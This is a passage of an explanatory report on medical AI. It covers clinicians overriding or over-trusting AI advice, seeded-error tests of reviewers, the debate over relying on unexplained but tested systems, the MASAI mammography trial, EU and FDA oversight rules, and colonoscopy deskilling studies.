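The third person should see both answers without knowing which came from the AI, so she judges the evidence rather than the source. An AI-written comparison is a weaker substitute if the same model wrote one of the answers. In the teammate trial, the AI also failed to display its comparison in 10% of cases where the doctor answered first.

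### When reviewers override correct advice

Doctors can gain almost nothing from using an AI model that is more accurate than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

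Everett and colleagues used the same cases in the teammate trial, where doctors gained seven to ten points. They attribute the gain to how their system presented its advice. The participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8% were first-time users, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested an AI on X-rays of children who might have a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. The AI alone detected 81.7% of true cases, while three radiologists detected 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it. With the AI, the radiologists correctly cleared 93% of children without the obstruction, up from 77.1%. They seem to have used it to dismiss false alarms, but not to find cases they had missed.

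Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that covered 106 experiments. Combining people with AI improved the results where the people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

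Medical Economics was reporting on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, which argues that AI alone may soon outperform doctors who use AI in parts of medicine. One reason the essay gives is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust advice from software even after learning that the software is more accurate. The essay says this aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. Two of its four authors have a financial interest in medical AI, and the essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases.

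Recent comparisons are less discouraging than the meta-analysis, but they don't show that doctors improve on the AI. In the teammate trial, doctors with AI scored slightly lower than AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports average scores of 33.8 for AI alone, 33.6 for physicians with AI and 29.0 for physicians alone, but it tested only five cases. In the experiment on explanations, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

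Written cases probably favour the AI, because someone has already examined the patient and recorded the important facts. A doctor at the bedside may notice that the record is wrong. The law may also require that a person be able to intervene, regardless of average results. A hospital can reduce harmful overrides by asking the reviewer to give a specific reason for each one, such as a test result the AI missed, and by having a colleague check overrides that would change treatment.

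### Planting errors to test the review

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among real outputs to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. The best seeded errors copy mistakes the AI has made and include some that specialists consider especially dangerous. Reviewers should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not when. Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the seeded errors and remove any that get through before they affect a patient.

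The test should also include correct answers that look surprising. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects anything unusual will get an excellent score.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a useful model for testing reviewers outside their normal work. The readers did not know the purpose of the study. They first saw five correct AI findings, which gave them some reason to trust the system. Each reader examined every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI and once without. This design shows how the AI changes each reader's answers, but it doubles the reading time.

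Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors. Their catch rate is 75%, but with only 60 errors, chance could have raised or lowered it considerably. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.75), n is the number of seeded errors (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which runs from roughly 63% to 84%. If the AI makes 500 errors in 10,000 reports, a 75% catch rate would leave 125 undetected, but the interval allows for about 80 to 185. With four times as many seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 69% to 80%.

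The calculation assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones and that reviewers catch or miss each one independently. Reporting dangerous errors separately also helps. If reviewers caught 45 of the 60 errors, including all 30 misspelled drug names, they caught only 15 of the other 30.

Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as the AI on their own, so a missed error doesn't always mean that the AI misled them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 55.8% figure, although it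 could be due to chance. To make this comparison, a hospital needs some cases in which doctors can't see the AI's advice.

#### Override rates

A low override rate may mean that the AI is usually right, that reviewers aren't checking, or that they make the same mistakes as the AI. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They saw the list before choosing, so their agreement can't show how accurate the list was.

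Two reviewers with the same override rate can differ greatly in how many errors they catch. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong and each reviewer rejects 40 reports, an override rate of 4%. One could reject 40 wrong reports and miss ten, while the other rejects 40 correct reports and misses all 50 wrong ones.

The override rate is more informative if the hospital knows how often the AI is wrong. If 5% of the AI's reports are wrong and reviewers override only 2% of all reports, they can't be catching more than 40% of the errors. Two other figures matter more. Seeded errors measure how often reviewers reject wrong outputs, and surprising correct answers measure how often they reject right ones.

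#### Time per case and reviewers' opinions

If a reviewer approves a ten-page report in eight seconds, she can't have read it. A longer time is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been doing something else. A more useful comparison is between the time reviewers spend on seeded errors they catch and the time they spend on those they miss. If they spent much less time on the missed errors, a smaller caseload may help. If the times are similar, the reviewers may need more expertise or better access to the evidence.

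Faster reviews are not necessarily less accurate. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, radiologists read scans more quickly with AI, and their accuracy did not change significantly. But they read every scan first without AI and then with it two weeks later, so familiarity with the scans may explain some of the increase in speed.

Reviewers' opinions are a poor substitute for these measurements. Nearly all the doctors in the teammate trial enjoyed working with the AI. In the food experiment, people who trusted the AI and liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Bo and colleagues found that people sometimes became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the AI's advice.

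A catch rate applies only to the AI system and the working conditions that the hospital tested. A new model may make fewer errors but more convincing ones, and reviewers who caught 75% of the old errors may catch a much smaller share of the new ones. When the supplier replaces the model, the hospital should repeat the test with errors from the new one. It should also repeat the test when it changes how the model's advice appears on the screen.

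## When a result may be used without being understood

A hospital can learn how often an AI system is right, and how often reviewers catch its errors, without anyone knowing how the system reaches its answers. Whether the hospital may act on results it has verified but does not understand is an old question in medicine.

### The case for relying on tested results

Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete explanation of how it works, and they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly as long without one. Researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. In each case, patients benefited because doctors acted on evidence that the treatment worked and did not wait for a full explanation.

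Treatments with plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Researchers had reasons to expect that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because high-risk participants who took the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who did not. A doctor who insisted on trial results would have served these patients better than one who could explain the treatment.

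Medical knowledge of causes is so patchy that a careful test is often better evidence than a good explanation. Preferring a simpler AI system because people can follow its reasoning can also lead to missed disease. If an opaque system finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a transparent one finds 80, choosing the transparent one means missing ten more cancers in every 100, and that choice should bring those patients some benefit in return. Doctors aren't fully transparent either. A doctor who lowers a dose for a frail patient with three other illnesses may be drawing on experience that she can't put into words.

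Science also depends on people trusting results they have not checked. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper. Hardwig concludes that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else has it. He also argues that a layperson who insists on thinking everything through for herself will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

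Hardwig also requires that a chain of trust end with someone who has the evidence. If a doctor trusts a guideline, whose writers trusted a trial, the chain ends with the people who ran the trial. If she trusts a chatbot's untested suggestion, it may not end with anyone who has the evidence. An AI system that has passed a good trial falls in between, because the trial team can't explain its individual answers but does have evidence that they are usually right. That evidence seems to satisfy Hardwig's condition for the claim that the system works, but not for any claim about why it works.

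#### What makes an opaque program reliable

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies similar reasoning to computer simulations. A computation is opaque to a person if she can't access and check all the steps that would justify its result. For many scientific computations, no human could do this in a lifetime. If justified belief required checking every step, scientists would have to stop believing the results of most of their simulations.

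Durán and Formanek hold that researchers may believe a result if a reliable process produced it, which they call computational reliabilism. They list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: verification and validation (whether the program computes what it should, and whether its output matches observation), robustness analysis (whether the result survives changes to the model), the past successes and failures of the methods, and expert knowledge.

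*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) argues that a high score alone is not enough reason to trust a program's results. In its example, from 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. The program scored about 0.95 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect. When they assigned the labels at random, it did no better than guessing, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the photographs.

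The program still could not reliably detect criminals. Its labels recorded whom the authorities wanted or had convicted, which depends on laws, policing and courts as well as on what people did. No accepted body of knowledge connects any of this to the distance between someone's eyes. Durán therefore requires not only that a program perform well technically, but also that its categories fit established scientific knowledge and that other researchers have had the chance to test, debate and replicate its results.

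Durán doesn't say how to weigh these indicators when they conflict, so a hospital can't use his account to decide whether a particular system has enough of them. But his account does show that arguing for a system's reliability requires some understanding. Someone has to know enough about crime, or cancer, to see whether the program is measuring the right thing, even though nobody needs to follow its calculations.

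### The case for understanding

People who rely on a tested system can overestimate how much they understand. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three versions of this mistake. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may think she can explain the phenomenon (the illusion of explanatory depth). Researchers in a field may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test (the illusion of exploratory breadth). They may also think a tool is neutral, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices (the illusion of objectivity).

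The first illusion has the most direct experimental support. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. In another, students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated their own knowledge. These participants were not scientists checking results in their own fields, so the experiments don't show how common the illusion is in laboratories.

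The other two illusions concern whole fields. Messeri and Crockett compare a science that relies too heavily on AI to a farm with one crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. Social science has narrowed in a similar way without AI. When online studies became popular, questionnaires became more common than observations of behaviour because they are easier to run online. Messeri and Crockett warn of a science in which "we produce more but understand less". More accurate models would not remove this danger, and might make it worse because people would trust them more.

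Heidari and Mohseni's argument is more demanding because they assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They write that people should use a vaccine from the oracle, but that a world that relied on the oracle could not explain why the vaccine works or carry on if the oracle were withdrawn.

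Three reasons have been given for wanting people to understand the results they use. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets people anticipate and correct failures, including those of the AI, which may not stay accurate in a new field or may not pursue the ends people want. And a society can't really decide its own course if it can't question the knowledge it acts on. The second reason is the most likely to persuade someone who cares only about results. For example, if nobody knows why a drug works, nobody can predict which other drug will block it, and a trial may have included too few patients taking both to reveal the problem.

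Under one proposed test, scientists should delegate a task to AI only if two conditions hold. First, their community must still be able to explain, defend and contest the resulting claims, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must continue to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. The first condition applies to the community as a whole, so an individual biologist may rely on statistics she could not derive.

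Medicine also offers a narrower reason to want understanding, one that does not depend on any view about the purpose of science. A patient's treatment depends on what the doctor does with an AI system's answer, as well as on the system's accuracy. Suppose an opaque system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and doctors accept everything it recommends. A more transparent system is right in only 870, but doctors who can follow its reasoning correct 50 of its 130 errors and wrongly change ten of its right answers, which leaves 910 right answers. With other numbers the opaque system would give better results, and explanations have sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, so a hospital has to measure how accurate its doctors' decisions are with its own system.

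A possible compromise is to use other software to explain an opaque system's answers after the fact. Critics object that such explanations only approximate what the system did. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximation can help clinicians predict how the system will behave, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions to others. This understanding is modest, since a doctor may learn which part of a scan influenced the answer without learning why that part indicates disease.

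### Three objections to requiring understanding

Heidari and Mohseni answer several objections to their position, and three of them bear directly on whether someone may use an unexplained result.

The most serious objection to requiring understanding is that people die while researchers work toward it. If a treatment would save 10,000 people a year, and researchers spend three months working out for themselves what an AI system has already found, about 2,500 people die during the delay. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework governs what science records as understood, and does not stop anyone from using a treatment that has passed clinical trials. This reply works for finished treatments, but it also concedes most of what defenders of reliability want, because patients get the drug whether or not researchers understand the result.

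The reply is weaker for research still under way, because Heidari and Mohseni's test asks people to keep the final judgment about what results mean, even if AI would do it faster and better. For emergencies, they offer an urgent-need track, which suspends the demand for understanding if the stakes are exceptional, a democratic process approves, the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later explanation. But heart disease kills enormous numbers of people every year without being an exceptional event, and a democratic process takes time. Heidari and Mohseni admit that explaining results that already work takes money away from finding new ones. Anyone who doesn't share their view of what science is for could reasonably think this too great a sacrifice in some fields.

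Another objection is that depending on others is normal, as Hardwig's physicists show. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a physicist relies on a colleague, somebody still understands the result and can be questioned and held responsible. This answer works well against a result that only the AI can defend, but less well against one with good trial evidence, because people can be questioned about the trial. Their own example of anaesthesia also counts against them, since surgeons relied on it for generations when no colleague could fully explain it. They allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, and insist only that science should aim at more. A doctor can accept that and still prescribe a drug whose effect is unexplained.

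The last objection is that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers, for example, could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that such knowledge used to pass to others, such as toolmakers and specialists, while AI can take over a task without anyone keeping the knowledge behind it. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the checking too. This difference is real, and it makes statistical software a poor comparison for AI.

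They say that what matters is whether a practice moves the community towards or away from understanding, but that can be hard to tell. Suppose a field has 100 verified findings and understands 90 of them. AI brings the total to 1,000, and people understand 300 of them. The share understood has fallen from 90% to 30%, but people understand more than three times as many findings as before. Heidari and Mohseni treat the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of a field's dependence on AI. That is reasonable, but a growing gap does not by itself show that understanding has declined. Showing a decline would require testing whether people can still do what they used to do.

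### Reliability shown by a trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden is a good example of strong evidence of reliability. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported its final results in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

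The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. A screening programme that misses more cancers should have more interval cancers.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
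| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the AI arrangement would pass if its interval cancer rate was less than 20% above that of standard reading. The ratio of the AI rate to the standard rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The arrangement therefore passed narrowly, which shows that it is not much worse than two radiologists. The difference was about 82 cancers against 93, which could easily be due to chance, so the result does not show that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%", as the AusDoc headline claims.

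The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), but it does not necessarily mean that patients benefited. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers. Some of these might never have made the woman ill, and finding them raises sensitivity without helping anyone. A clear fall in interval cancers would have largely removed this doubt. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is somewhat reassuring because the latter are more often harmless.

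Lund University also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Because the results were no worse, a screening programme could reasonably adopt the arrangement for that reason alone. Nobody had to explain why a particular mammogram scored 10. The funding came from cancer charities, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government. This matters because a layperson who can't assess the evidence can still ask who had an interest in the outcome. Hardwig counts such an interest among the few good grounds a layperson has for refusing to defer to an expert.

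But the MASAI trial tested radiologists and software together. The radiologists could still look at each image and disagree with the AI, and they understood breast cancer even if they did not understand the score. The trial is therefore good evidence for letting people who know the subject use an opaque tool, but it did not test the software without such people.

### Conditions for using an unexplained result

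Before a hospital or laboratory relies on an AI system that nobody can explain, it needs evidence from its own setting that the system works, a clear idea of where that evidence applies, a way to notice when the system gets worse, and a way to stop using it.

The evidence should come from new cases, with the people and equipment that will be involved in ordinary use. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to what local clinicians considered best. (The local clinicians may sometimes have been wrong, but a hospital would want to know about the disagreement before using the system.)

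A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than people tend to think. If a system gets n independent cases right in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 correct answers in a row, the true error rate could still be about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a hospital would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

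The range of validity covers the patients, equipment, task and software version. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the product in MASAI as Transpara 1.7.0. A later version may well be better, but it is not the one that was tested on 53,000 women. The participants were aged 40 to 74 and lived in a country where two radiologists read each mammogram. The comparison would be different in a country where only one does.

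The easiest mistake to make when using a result without understanding it is to use it for the wrong task. A program that predicted which patients would die of pneumonia gave people with asthma a lower risk than others. This was accurate under existing care, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But if a hospital had used the program to decide who could safely go home, some patients with asthma would have missed that care and died. It took someone who knew how hospitals treat these patients to see the problem.

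Monitoring has to detect drift, a change in a system's accuracy caused by changes in the patients, the equipment or the way people use it. Outcomes are often too rare or too slow for this. At the MASAI rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 15 or 16 interval cancers. If the rate rose by 30%, it would expect about 20, but even at the original rate, chance would produce 20 or more in roughly one year out of six. The clinic might also have to wait up to two years to find out. It would do better to pool its figures with other clinics and watch measures that respond sooner, such as how many mammograms score 10 each month. A sudden change in that number after the clinic replaces an X-ray machine would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody has yet missed a cancer.

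Finally, the hospital has to be able to stop using the system in practice. Someone needs the authority to switch it off, and it helps to agree beforehand on what would justify doing so. The hospital also needs another way to do the work. If a programme reduces its radiologists in line with the 44% drop in reading, returning to two readers for every mammogram would require nearly 80% more reading than the remaining staff do now, and the programme couldn't continue screening at the same pace.

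These conditions work for results that come in large numbers and that later events prove right or wrong. They help little with a single claim, such as that the Atlantic's currents are close to collapse, because a good record on other questions is weak evidence about that claim. Unless such a claim has been proved or replicated, nobody should act on it as established until experts who understand the arguments have examined it.

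### Keeping track of what nobody understands

If people use unexplained results, other researchers need to know which ones they are. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for findings that are verified but not understood.

1. A paper that reports an AI-found result states whether any person can explain why it holds.
2. An argument that relies on such a finding says so.
3. Funders pay for research that turns verified findings into understood ones, and institutions give researchers credit for it.
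4. This research starts with the findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those on which many others depend, and those that affect decisions about what people should pursue.

Suppose trials show that the drug from the hospital's report prevents heart attacks, but not by lowering C-reactive protein. Doctors may prescribe it, and the paper says that nobody knows why it works. If another team then proposes a similar drug for strokes because it "works the same way", the second rule requires them to disclose that the first drug's mechanism is unknown. Millions of people might take the first drug for decades, so finding its mechanism would rank high under the fourth rule. Understanding the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also rank high, because so many other theorems depend on that result, while an unexplained theorem that nobody has used yet could wait.

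The second rule is probably the most useful, because it takes one sentence and prevents later readers from mistaking a working result for an explained one. A weakness of the first is that its label allows only a yes or a no, although Heidari and Mohseni say that understanding comes in degrees. Researchers under an illusion of explanatory depth would also answer yes in good faith. Heidari and Mohseni expect reviewers to catch false claims of understanding by questioning the authors. A reviewer could ask them to predict, without AI, what would happen if patients took half the dose or had no inflammation to begin with, and to explain why. If they can only repeat the trial result, they do not yet have an explanation.

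### What the law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

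Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to explain how a system reached a particular answer. A radiologist who knows where a mammography program tends to fail, and who can overrule it, could meet the article's requirements without knowing why the program gave a scan a score of 10. The Act does not cover AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so it has little bearing on most hypotheses and proofs that laboratories produce.

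Hospitals do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The original Act put most medical software that needs outside approval in the second group.

American law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. In its current guidance, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data and testing lie behind it, and what information about the patient is missing. Software for decisions that a clinician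 must make within minutes generally does not meet this condition, because she has no time for the review.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and ask for evidence that it is safe and effective. Programs that read medical images are devices in any case. In effect, a developer can either show clinicians the reasons for a recommendation or show the regulator that the product works. This is similar to the choice between understanding and reliability, but the evidence of reliability is often weaker than MASAI's. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to earlier ones, without requiring a large randomised trial.

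Under the revised guidance, the agency is also more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Earlier guidance favoured lists of options, but the radiologists in the experiment on explanations followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list.

Both sets of rules assume that a person who can review a recommendation will review it well. Ben Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot perform the functions the policies give them. He thought the policies could make matters worse by protecting faulty systems from scrutiny, because an agency can point to the human in charge instead of showing that the system should be in use.

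Green wrote about governments, before most people had used a chatbot. The planted-error trial gives his argument some support in medicine, because the errors still misled doctors with training in AI. Telling overseers about automation bias may satisfy a rule without protecting patients. But reviewers do catch some errors, so Green's evidence is a better reason to test human oversight than to abandon it.

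He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using it is appropriate and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. In a hospital, that evidence could include the share of errors planted as a test that reviewers caught and the share of correct answers they wrongly rejected. A regulator could ask for both figures without having to decide how much the reviewers understood.

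## Whether experts who use AI lose the skill to check it

A hospital may test its reviewers and find that they catch most of an AI system's errors. That result could be out of date within a year, even if the software and staff stay the same, because working with the system may make the reviewers worse at their own jobs.

Experts who use AI could lose the skill to check it in several ways, including through lack of practice, which Bainbridge described in plant operators. *Ontological deskilling* reports the same concern about physicians' expertise.

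Experts may also search less actively when they use AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. AI software can draw a box on the screen around anything suspicious. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance when the software was on.

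Experts may instead make less effort because they have got used to help. A few weeks without the software might undo that habit, whereas a lost skill needs retraining. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds "mis-skilling", or picking up wrong habits from wrong AI output, which can happen at any stage of a career.

To show that AI has caused a loss of skill, researchers have to measure how well people work without it before and after a period of using it, and compare the change with that in people who never used it. Suppose endoscopists working unaided find polyps in 30% of patients before a year of using AI and in 26% afterwards. If colleagues at a clinic without AI fell from 30% to 27% over the same year, AI would account for only about one of the four points.

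Results with AI are no substitute for measuring unaided skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a game with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 of 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without help. When the help stopped, they had no reliable advantage, and those who had done better with AI tended to do worse without it. Yet the people who had used AI rated their own unaided success more highly than the other group did. The players weren't experts, but the result is a good reason to test unaided skill directly instead of asking people whether they have kept it.

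### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence about trained professionals comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The study's main measure was the adenoma detection rate. An adenoma is a polyp that can turn into cancer, and the rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one (the study also counted cancers). Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate doesn't measure how many adenomas the doctor finds in each patient, so finding one of a patient's four adenomas raises it as much as finding all four.

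The centres introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, doctors used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction because doctors were still getting used to the software. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

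| Centre | Adenomas found before AI arrived | Adenomas found without AI, after it arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) | −6.0 |

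The 95% confidence interval for the overall fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But much of the fall comes from Centre 3. Without that centre, the fall would be about 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* describes the study as showing that AI improves detection while it is in use. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734) on days with AI. That rate was higher than on days without AI in the same period, though the difference could be chance, and lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced.

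### How much of the fall other causes could explain

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from whatever else changed that winter. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) give a rough idea of how much detection drifts by itself in a large American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. The detection rate at 97 veterans' facilities without AI fell by only 0.7 points between the two periods they compared. Ordinary drift therefore seems unlikely to explain a six-point fall, although an average over 97 facilities hides larger changes at individual ones.

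Workload is a more specific possible explanation. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Either could account for the whole fall, since doctors would only have had to miss adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would otherwise have found them. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether workload was the cause.

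The doctors may not have been twice as busy, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic procedures, so if these patients took slots that screening patients had left, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the count did. All four centres also contributed almost exactly 200 procedures to the first period, which is odd. If the researchers used a fixed number from each, the near doubling would be weak evidence of a change in workload.

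The suspension makes differences between patients more of a concern, but the differences the researchers recorded explain little. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by nearly 30 percentage points to explain the fall. The median age went only from 62 to 59. The second group also had more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate slightly. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

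Missing information about the patients could matter more. The researchers didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second, and the reason makes a big difference to what doctors find. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, compared with 30% of patients with symptoms. A hidden change in the mix of patients could plausibly account for a few of the six points, but it would have to be large to explain all of them.

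Rates fell most at the centres where they started high, which can happen when performance returns to normal after an unusually good period (regression to the mean). This undermines UCSF CODEX's conclusion that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But regression to the mean doesn't explain why rates also fell at the two centres where they started low, unless all four centres had just had an unusually good autumn.

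*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas declined significantly, and says this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main rate, and that fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of advanced adenomas was flat, which is more reassuring, though these are rare enough that the study could have missed even a large fall.

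The doctors probably did find fewer adenomas that winter, but the study can't establish that AI was the reason. If AI was the reason, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first, and three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over 27 years. Less effort or less active searching would explain the drop better. Budzyń and two of his co-authors call the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and to other critics.

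### Studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers used propensity-score matching, which pairs patients who had a similar chance of being examined with AI given their recorded characteristics. This left 2,356 patients in each group.

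Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced got better at finding them unaided, and those with lower rates showed no significant change. The period was much longer than three months, and, as in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without AI throughout.

The matching made the patients comparable, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. Endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, and that improvement could hide some harm from AI. A published comment, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), also notes that doctors found larger adenomas significantly more often in the group without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. It suggests that the software distracted doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually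 hard to overlook, so it seems at least as likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching did not account for.

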